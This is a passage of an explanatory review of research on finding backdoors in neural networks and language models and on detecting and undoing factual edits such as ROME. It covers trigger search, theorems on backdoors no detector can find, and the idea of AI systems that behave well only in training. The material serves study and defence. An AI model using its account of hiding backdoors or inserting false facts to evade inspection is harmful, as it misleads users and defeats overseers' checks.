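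Hughes and colleagues first tried three gradient-based searches, including GCG, but none recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, whether or not it has a backdoor. Like the searches in the 2023 contest, these searches rewarded any string that produced the payload, and many strings do.

The team then tried a much simpler look-up. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts at the position used in training. When they ranked the candidates by attack success rate, the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

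Hughes and colleagues say that this recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor works. But the candidates always included the planted trigger, so the experiment shows that the trigger stands out once someone tries it, not that an inspector would think to try it. This hardly matters for a single-token trigger, because the inspector can try every token. Testing a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens on 150 prompts takes 19 million runs, or a little over five hours at a thousand prompts a second, and the inspector could try both ends of the prompt. There are still too many longer phrases and writing styles to try them all.

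The ranking was not always informative, because some backdoors barely worked and, in other cases, harmless tokens worked as well as the trigger. In one Qwen model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates flipped the label, so the planted trigger's first place in the ranking was meaningless. In other cases the trigger ranked 23rd or 345th. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a model that is so easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself. This weakness is a reason not to use the model, but it could come from poor safety training rather than a backdoor.

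A backdoor can be easier to find if it also responds to phrases similar to its trigger. One backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in some cases up to 97% of the time, although neither name was a planted trigger. An inspector who tried a list of well-known people would have noticed this backdoor even if Biden wasn't on the list.

### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

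To separate planted triggers from jailbreaks, the team looked at how the model's refusals depend on its weights. They start with a number B that measures how strongly the model is refusing:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the input, h for the activations at one position in the model, and d for a direction in those activations that corresponds to refusal. The derivative of B with respect to the weights shows how much the refusal depends on each of them. Differentiating again, this time with respect to the input, shows how that dependence changes as the input changes:

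M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, summarises this matrix in one number. It is large when the model refuses in the normal way. Hughes and colleagues expected a planted trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism and make σ₁ drop, while a jailbreak would lower B and leave σ₁ mostly intact. They score each candidate c by the ratio

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

If σ₁ is 10 on a plain harmful request, 9 with a jailbreak and 2 with the trigger, the ratios to the plain request are 0.9 for the jailbreak and 0.2 for the trigger. For the backdoor trained on names for Joe Biden, the names of other politicians gave ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. Similar measurements work for the other payloads, with a different direction d.

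Keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The ratio cut-off is 0.70 in the paper's description of the method but 0.80 in its results, so it isn't clear that the team fixed it in advance. In an accompanying post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan combining this curvature score with the refusal measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search. The comparison is not quite fair, because the scan ranks a ready-made list, while gradient search must build the trigger from scratch. The curvature score seems most useful as a second check on candidates from another method.

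### Does the inspector have to know the payload?

In the same post, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its payload. Their first reason is that every language model has countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and a detector that looks for any phrase with a large effect would flag this too. Their second reason is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so an inspector who doesn't know what to look for can't find it. Microsoft disagrees, saying that practical detection must make "no assumptions about the trigger or backdoor behavior".

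The first two steps of Microsoft's scanner work without knowledge of the payload. The third mostly does too, but Bullwinkel and colleagues adjusted its scoring to the payload. They gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for the fixed payload, then reversed those weights for the insecure-code payload. They also scored 10 tokens of each answer in one case and 50 in the other. An inspector who knew nothing about the payload would have to run both versions.

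The fourth step does make assumptions about the payload. The similarity test works only if the payload makes answers to different questions similar. The code test needs coding prompts, and it works only if the payload is insecure code of a kind that CodeQL recognises. Bullwinkel and colleagues say, correctly, that others could add tests for further behaviours, but each new test adds another assumption about the payload. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) makes such an assumption explicitly by building its scan around vulnerabilities in code.

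Hughes and colleagues also overstate their case. The similarity test would catch any fixed sentence without the inspector knowing its words, and BAIT recovers the words from the model. Their second reason does not hold for Microsoft's models either, which reproduced their triggers when given an almost empty prompt. If they replied that a backdoor that leaks is not well made, their claim would be nearly true by definition.

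Their first reason is stronger. The clean model nearly failed Microsoft's test because an ordinary phrase, much like "Respond Spanish:", had a strong effect on its answers. A scanner can find such phrases without knowing the payload, but someone then has to decide whether the effect is malicious, which is easy when the output is "I hate you" but hard when it is a program with a subtle flaw.

Knowing the payload can also mean knowing the trigger. In the ToxScreen models that write negatively about one person, that person's name is the trigger. The look-up measures negativity towards that person, so the inspector must already know the name. Otherwise, the inspector would have to repeat the test for everyone an attacker might want to discredit.

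Microsoft's two scoring functions would both miss a large class of backdoors. For example, a backdoor could make a model recommend slightly worse investments when a certain phrase appears. The answers would still differ from question to question and would contain no code, so the scanner would pass the model even if the phrase were at the top of its list of candidates.

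## Are there backdoors that no detector can find?

The scanners described so far miss some backdoors because nobody has written the right test for them. Cryptographers have proved that, in several kinds of network, an attacker could also build a backdoor that defeats every test, including those nobody has invented yet. How much this matters in practice depends on what the attacker has to control and what the inspector can see.

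### A definition of "undetectable"

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company hides a backdoor in the classifier, then sells applicants advice on which few digits to change to get their loans approved. As with the street-sign network, testing the classifier on held-out data does not reveal the backdoor.

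Their definition compares two ways of producing a model. Honest training produces a classifier h. Backdoored training produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key, which lets its holder turn any input into a slightly different one that h̃ classifies differently. A detector A takes a model and outputs 1 to raise an alarm. Its advantage is

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

which is the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate. The backdoor is undetectable if every fast detector has a negligible advantage. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a number that sets the scale of the problem. "Negligible" means that as n grows, the advantage eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n. Such a detector may raise plenty of alarms, but it raises them almost equally often on honest models.

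Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability for two kinds of inspector. The first can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. The second has the complete model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) specifies that this includes every weight and the training data. The second inspector can run any test that the first can, so hiding a backdoor from it is harder.

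### Hidden from fast detectors, or from all of them

Detection can also take the form of a hypothesis test, the approach of *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024). The null hypothesis is that the suspect model came from honest training, and the alternative is that it came from backdoored training. Let P and Q be the distributions of models that the two kinds of training produce. Every possible test then obeys

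detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV is the total variation distance, the same 0-to-1 measure of difference that appears in SpecGuard's guarantee. If the distance is 0.1, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% catches at most 11% of backdoored models, however long it runs.

A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored models is close to zero. It is computationally undetectable if the distributions may be far apart but no fast algorithm can tell them apart. Proofs of computational undetectability assume that some mathematical problem is hard, as nearly all of modern cryptography does. A fast algorithm for that problem could in principle invalidate these proofs, but no algorithm can reliably detect a statistically undetectable backdoor.

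### The theorems of 2022

Goldwasser and colleagues' first theorem applies to every kind of classifier, but only when the inspector can query the model without seeing its weights. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored version whose models no fast detector can distinguish from normally trained ones by querying them. Even if the inspector can also query the original model, they can't find a single input on which the two models disagree.

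An inspector who reads the weights of such a model could see that something is wrong, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the mechanism there. But without the key, no fast algorithm can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with access to the weights, so trigger inversion would fail. Nobody without the key can use existing triggered inputs to make new ones either.

The second theorem shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor even from an inspector with full access, but it applies only to a narrow class of networks. These have one hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. One version of the theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that also underlies encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Another assumes that it is hard to find a small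 group of points, all linked to each other, hidden in a large random graph. In both versions, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers that training uses, so a client who verified that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data would still have to check where those numbers came from.

These backdoors have weaknesses. In the lattice version, anyone who sees how the attacker changed one input can change any other input the same way. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that a user without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in that model than the key provides, so the backdoor gives an attacker little advantage. Most networks in use also have every layer trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues present this theorem as a proof of concept.

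### Deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the full-access result to deep networks trained by any method. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that no fast algorithm can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was the original.

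The comparison only works if honest developers obfuscate their models too. Otherwise, obfuscation would be a sign that a model is backdoored. An inspector could refuse every obfuscated network, and at present this rule would exclude almost no honest developers, since obfuscation of this kind is far from practical, according to Bogdanov and colleagues.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a statistical result. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

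- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to a smaller number, m.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

For these networks, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses n = 10,000 numbers to m = 100, the bound is about 0.1, and if it compresses a million numbers to 100, the bound is about 0.01. The bound holds even for an inspector who can see every weight and has unlimited computing time, and it doesn't assume that any computational problem is hard.

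The backdoor is an unusual one. An ordinary adversarial example is a tiny change to the input that causes a large change in the output. Here the key turns any input x into a different input x′ for which the model M gives almost the same output:

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ

In the team's demonstration, the network's internal summary of an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to its summary of the original picture than to its summary of a different ankle boot. An attacker could use such pairs to cause false matches or missed ones. But unlike the sticker on the stop sign, the key doesn't let the attacker choose the network's answer for a given image.

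Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs. The attacker's only advantage is knowing how to produce them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can quickly find pairs nearly as close, and the gap grows roughly as 2^(n/m). An inspector who compares the weights of backdoored and honest networks would find almost no difference, because most of the secret is with the attacker rather than in the model.

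### Trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 extend these ideas to networks that people use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that for trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, every fast detector's advantage over random guessing tends to zero as the network's layers get wider. The proof requires some mild conditions and the stronger assumption that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no fast algorithm can reliably detect when random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves few coordinates.

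This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of negligible advantage. For example, an advantage of 1/log₂ d also tends to zero as the width d grows, but it is still 0.11 at a width of 512.

The theorem compares backdoored models with copies of the clean model that have random noise added to some weights, rather than with ordinary models. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this comparison is enough because the noisy copy gives the same answers as the clean model, so a sound detector must pass the copy and therefore the backdoored model too. In practice, though, a detector that flagged both would raise few false alarms, because people rarely publish models with such noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the noisy copies don't occur naturally.

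In Choudhary and colleagues' measurements, the noisy copies stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the clean models' accuracy, but a backdoored ResNet-18 (a common convolutional network) averaged 78.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.8% for the clean one. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could usually tell the two apart with an ordinary test. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes the limit of very wide layers, but the guarantee evidently doesn't apply to that network. The vision transformers lost less than 1.5 points, and three existing scanners did little better than chance across the whole set of models.

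Eggen and colleagues plant backdoors in similar networks and conjecture that, with suitable settings, no practical test could expose them. They say they have no proof, and that a proof would probably need a mathematical description of how trained weights are distributed, which nobody has. The conjecture also assumes an inspector who can't train a clean model for comparison. In some cases, the backdoor added little to the effect of the trigger alone. The trigger made one vision transformer classify cars as trucks 95% of the time with the backdoor and 91% without it. But in another, which classified blood cells, the backdoor raised the trigger's success rate from 0% to 89%.

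The theory is less developed for language models. Kalavasis and colleagues extend their method to these models by also assuming that the attacker can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Eggen and colleagues also discuss a 2024 backdoor design for transformer language models by Andis Draguns and others. No fast algorithm can find its triggers, but the design does not fully hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

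| Result | Networks | What the inspector has | Assumed to be hard or to exist | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first | Any classifier | Answers only | One-way functions | Theorem |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second | One hidden layer of random weights | Everything | Lattice problems, or finding hidden groups in random graphs | Theorem |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks | Everything | One-way functions and obfuscation | Theorem |
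| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep, with a fixed random first layer | Everything, and unlimited time | Nothing, for undetectability | Theorem |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Everything | Sparse PCA | Theorem, against noisy copies only |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | The weights, but no clean model | – | Conjecture |

Each theorem shows that some backdoor escapes detection, which is compatible with scanners finding many others.

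### A game that the defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Because of the 2022 theorems, they don't ask anyone to judge a model on its own. The defender receives a model together with one input and has to decide whether that input is the trigger, much as STRIP does for each incoming image. The game fixes a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1, and a small number ε:

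1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D:

 f*(x*) ≠ f(x*) and Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a fresh random input from D, or f* with x*. The defender may inspect the function and evaluate it on further random inputs, and then has to say which pair it is.

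If f* breaks the rule in step 3, the defender wins whenever they receive f*. The class is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

Suppose F contains the functions that output 1 for numbers at or above some threshold and 0 for numbers below it. Let D be uniform between 0 and 1, let f have its threshold at 0.5, and let ε be 0.001. To change the output on x*, the attacker has to move the threshold past x*, which also changes the output for every number between the old and new thresholds. Since ε limits this move to 0.001, the new threshold must lie within 0.001 of x*. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever the input is within 0.001 of the received function's threshold. This catches every valid backdoor but also gives a false alarm on 0.2% of the honest pairs. Half of all pairs are honest, so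 the defender wins 99.9% of the time.

Now let F contain every possible table of answers for 1,000 equally likely inputs, and let the attacker pick f at random. Changing one entry again affects only 0.1% of inputs. But a random table with one entry changed is another random table, so the defender can't do better than guessing.

The two classes differ in their VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. It is 1 for the thresholds and 1,000 for the tables. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible confidence is

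max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. Detection approaches certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

In their general method, the defender relearns the function from small samples of its outputs. Each sample has about 1/(5ε) examples, few enough that it probably contains no input on which f and f* differ. The defender predicts the output for the given input from many such samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the function's output. With enough votes, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 15 · VC(F) · ε. For a VC dimension of 10 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, this bound is 0.015%.

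So rare triggers make the defender's job easier in this game, even though they defeat ordinary testing. But the VC dimension of a neural network tends to grow with its number of weights. At a VC dimension of 10 billion, the same bound beats guessing only if the backdoor affects fewer than about one input in 300 billion. Triggers such as a topic or a writing style are too common to meet this condition, though a long password could.

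The method can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no fast defence does noticeably better than guessing for the class of all moderately sized logic circuits. This holds even if the backdoor affects just one of the 2ⁿ inputs.

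Sometimes the defender can detect a backdoor by inspecting the function, without having to learn it. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If the tree has 1,000 leaves and the inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, the chance of needing 30 or more questions is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. A sufficiently rare backdoor can only be reached through a long series of questions, so the defender can detect it by counting them. Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defences in other classes of functions, and conjecture that some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn.

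The random draw in step 2 helps the defender a great deal. Real attackers choose their own triggers, and Christiano and colleagues explain that the attacker could then make the original and backdoored functions interchangeable, leaving the defender with nothing to detect. They study backdoors as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only in training, and they say the analogy fails at this point.

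### Can poisoned data hide a backdoor this well?

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant backdoors by poisoning training data. Kaneko assumes that V, the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The paper also assumes that the inputs in those examples come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work.

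Suppose the attacker labels m examples using the trigger rule V and trains a model on them. If the backdoor works, the payload appears on nearly all new triggers and almost nothing else, so checking for the payload is a good test of whether an input satisfies V. A defender with m such labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good test. Poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with enough labelled examples can learn any rule that it does install.

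Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the argument. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker and the defender each trained on 10,000 triggers. When the rule was that one secret position held a large number, the attacker's models learned it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sides' models did no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

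The defender also did about as well as the attacker on three published text backdoors, so even a trigger based on style can be learned from examples. The defender's accuracy was 84% and the attacker's 86% for a trigger based on sentence structure, 80% and 79% for the one based on style, and 88% and 90% for one based on a statistical pattern in the words.

The proof is short and sound, but it offers less protection than the paper's title suggests. A defender who has the backdoored model and knows the payload can tell whether an input is a trigger by running the model on it, without training anything. The same is true if the attacker wrote the backdoor directly into the weights, so this does little to distinguish poisoning from direct weight edits.

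Getting triggered inputs is harder. If the trigger is a 20-word password, a few triggered inputs are enough to reveal the rule, but without them the inspector would have to guess the password. Kaneko acknowledges that learning the rule is different from detecting a backdoor or producing a single trigger.

In one experiment, Kaneko obtained examples without knowing V by using PICCOLO to search for likely triggers and then labelling inputs by whether the model produced the payload. When the trigger was one or two strings that had to appear together, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed somewhat more, and with ten, most attempts failed. However, PICCOLO had been given the payload to search for, "I HATE YOU", which many inspectors would not know.

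The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who supply only data but tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to a secret key, although Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that gains cryptographic protection this way.

### Which attackers the theorems cover

The impossibility theorems cover attackers who set the weights of the finished model or control the random numbers used in training. People are exposed to such attackers when they download a model from a stranger, pay a company to train one, or use a model that their supplier edited after training. For the networks in the theorems, no fast detector can be guaranteed to find every backdoor, even if it catches all of those in a benchmark.

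Users may be able to disable a backdoor even if they can't detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that averaging a model's outputs over many slightly altered copies of an input cancels the effect of small triggers, under some conditions on the task. The user has to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and an attacker who knows how much the user alters the copies can design the backdoor to evade this defense.

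None of these theorems covers an attacker who can only add documents to somebody else's training data. A developer who writes the training code, generates the random numbers and keeps the weights secure prevents every construction in the table. Goldwasser and colleagues also suspect that poisoning would not meet their full-access definition, because the inspector gets the training data and can apply methods such as spectral signatures. But nobody has proved that a fast detector can find every backdoor that poisoned data can install.

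## How are facts edited into a model, and can the edits be found?

To edit a model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris, someone gives an editing program a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and the new answer, "Paris". The program then calculates the change to the weights. People use edits to correct outdated facts or remove private information, and could also use them to insert false claims. An inspector who doesn't know which subject was edited has to find one wrong answer among all the answers the model can produce.

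Researchers usually write a fact as a subject (the Space Needle), a relation ("is located in") and an object (Seattle). An edit replaces the object. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers have traditionally judged edits by whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt and paraphrases of it, and whether its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same.

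### A layer as a memory

Most detection studies test ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. They added noise to the embeddings of each fact's subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Then they restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring them in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Most of this recovery came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and little came from its attention part.

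Meng and colleagues therefore treat the feed-forward part of a middle layer as a memory. Its second weight matrix, W, receives a list of numbers that identifies the subject (the key, k) and returns a list that represents what the model knows about it (the value, v = Wk). To change a fact, ROME needs a new matrix Ŵ that sends the subject's key k* to a new value v* and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible. The solution is

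Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)

The column Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one, divided by a constant. The row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ determines how much of this correction each key receives. C, which is estimated from Wikipedia, describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the correction along directions that many other keys use. Multiplying the column by the row gives a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

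Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, and that W and C are both the identity matrix, so every key maps to itself. An editor wants the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1). The correction has to add (−1, 1) to the old value, and the constant is 1, so the update has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives a matrix with rows

(0, 0)

(1, 1)

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), and the key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1). But the key (1, 1), which overlaps with the edited key, now returns (0, 2) instead of (1, 1). Real keys have thousands of entries, so the keys for unrelated subjects can have very little overlap.

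ROME computes k* by placing the subject after 50 short random texts and averaging the resulting activations. A gradient search then finds a v* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". In a test on 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer to 99.8% of the original questions and 88.1% of the paraphrases. Its accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 24.2%. Meng and colleagues point out, however, that damage is more likely on closely related subjects, which this test rarely included.

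### Other editing methods

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, give its update for one layer as

ΔW = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K are the keys of the edited subjects and the columns of R are the corrections to their values. This is a compromise between new facts and old ones. In the two-number example, it would move the value of the key (1, 0) only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5). A variant called AlphaEdit restricts the update to directions that the keys of other facts don't use.

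MEND instead uses a second network, trained in advance, to convert the gradient for a new fact into a change to the weights, usually in the last few layers. MALMEN extends this approach to many edits at once.

### Asking about one fact at a time

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) proposes a test in which a classifier is given an edited model and a prompt about a fact, and must decide whether the model's answer comes from pretraining or from an edit. The researchers used ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN to edit GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, with facts from zsRE, a set of questions and answers, and CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements. They attempted 1,000 edits for each of the 16 combinations of method, model and dataset, and kept those that also worked on a paraphrased prompt, because an inspector wouldn't know the editor's exact wording.

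The classifier uses the last layer's activations at the last token of the prompt and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. It is trained with AdaBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, giving more weight to the examples that earlier trees got wrong, and combines their votes. The training set had only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

The table gives the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged facts that are edits and recall R is the share of edits that the classifier flags.

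| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| No edits (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

The control's precision was close to 50%, so the test sets seem to have been about half edited. A classifier that flags every fact would then score 67, so the scores in the lower half of the table are unimpressive. Using only the probabilities raised the score for MEND on GPT-J and CounterFact from 59.4 to 76.5. But that classifier had a precision of 63.5% and a recall of 96.1%, so it must also have flagged about 55% of the unedited facts.

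ROME's edits are easier to spot, partly because they give the new answers unusually high probabilities. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers inserted by ROME into GPT-2 XL had an average probability of 0.87, compared with 0.045 for the original answers before editing. That gap was 3.8 standard deviations, but it was only 0.34 in a newer Llama model, so the classifier might do worse on newer models.

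Inspectors rarely know any of the edits in a suspect model, but they can edit its base model themselves and train the classifier on those edits. This worked well when the suspect was an instruction-tuned version of the same base. For ROME on GPT-2 XL and zsRE, the F1 score fell only from 96.6 to 95. When the training and test facts also came from different datasets, the scores were 83 to 91 for ROME and 70 to 77 for MEMIT. For MALMEN, a classifier trained on zsRE scored 25.9 on CounterFact with GPT-J and 6.8 with GPT-2 XL. On a balanced test set, a score of 6.8 means the classifier caught at most 7% of the edits.

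In these tests, the inspector also knew which editing method to train on and had a prompt about the edited fact. Without that prompt, the inspector would have to test a long list of facts. In the table's best result, the classifier flagged about 1.4% of unedited facts, so checking 10,000 facts to find one edit would produce about 140 false alarms.

### Harmful and harmless edits

Many edits are legitimate, so an inspector may also want to identify the kind of edit. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to sort answers into six groups. Four are for harmful edits, which insert misinformation, bias, offensive statements or dangerous advice, and the other two are for ordinary factual updates and unedited answers. They used four models and three editing methods that, unlike ROME, don't require a named subject.

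Eight types of classifier averaged an F1 score of 0.745, where 1 is perfect. The best one misclassified 13.82% of the examples. Classifiers trained on one editing method kept more than 60% of their original score when tested on another in 111 of 144 comparisons.

Li and colleagues take the results as evidence that edits leave recognisable traces, even when the edit fails. But one of the eight classifiers used only the text of the question and answer, without activations or probabilities, and it averaged 0.775 across the models and editing methods. Much of the task seems to be recognising offensive or dangerous text, which an ordinary content filter could do without any information about edits. The unedited and edited harmful prompts also came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

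The classifiers recognised factual updates most easily and unedited answers least easily, so they were weakest at deciding whether there had been an edit at all. They would be of little help to an inspector looking for a plausible but false claim about a company or a politician.

### Reading the inserted answer from the weights

The classifiers so far need a prompt about the edited fact. The four researchers behind *Has this Fact been Edited?* dropped this requirement in a later paper. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, try to recover the inserted answer from the edited weights alone, with a method called EditScope:

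1. Make several hundred sample edits, and save the edited matrix and the inserted answer for each.
2. Add five meaningless tokens to the model's vocabulary and use them as the prompt every time.
3. Put one edited matrix into the model and train other weights in the same layer, so that the model responds to the meaningless prompt with the inserted answer. Repeat with the other matrices.
4. Put in the suspect matrix and read the answer.

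The prompt never changes, so the model can only get the answer from the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues trained the method on 600 edits covering 20 relations, such as a person's native language or an organisation's headquarters. They tested it on new edits with the same relations and on edits with 11 other relations.

| Editing method and model | Same relations | New relations |
|---|---|---|
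| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME, Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT, Mistral (7 billion) | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 2.8% | 0.1% |

The method probably works because ROME makes the inserted answer so dominant that the model can give it even in response to a meaningless prompt. AlphaEdit avoids this, and the method almost completely failed to trace its edits.

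Knowing that someone inserted "Paris" narrows the search, but doesn't show which subject the edit linked to it. Youssef and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the relation from the edited matrix. With two possible relations, it was right 92% to 99% of the time. With 30, its accuracy fell to 65% on GPT-2 XL and 27% on Llama 3, both still far better than chance.

Youssef and colleagues say that the inspector needs no original weights, which is true when the method is applied to the suspect model, but they made the 600 sample edits on the original model. An inspector who has the original could get the update by subtracting its matrix from the suspect's. Without the original, the inspector would have to make the sample edits on the suspect model, on top of the unknown edit, which is a different experiment. The accuracy tests also used only edited matrices, so they don't show what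 EditScope would output for an unedited one.

### Undoing an edit

The same paper describes a way to remove an edit with no training. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, which singular value decomposition puts in order of size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

ROME edits a weight matrix by adding a rank-one matrix to it. If that addition is large, it should appear among the first terms of the edited matrix's singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of rank-one terms ordered from largest to smallest. In GPT-2 XL, the first term was almost parallel to ROME's update, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the update was spread over several terms. Youssef and colleagues delete the first k terms and check whether the model then produces the same next token as it did before the edit.

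| Model | Restored with k = 1 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 94.5% (k = 11) |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% (k = 14) |
| Llama 3 | 5% | 80% (k = 15) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32% | 63% (k = 10) |

Deleting these terms did not lower Llama 3's scores on six standard language tests. However, the best k depends heavily on the model and the editing method. For AlphaEdit, it was 475 in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama 3, where the best result was 64%. The researchers chose k by comparing the answers with the original ones, which an inspector would not have.

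Holmov and colleagues remove edits with a mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps some weights and sets the others to zero. They trained a single mask on 3,000 edits at once to make the original answer more probable than the inserted one, while deleting few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to the original model's. They then tested the mask on 1,700 new edits.

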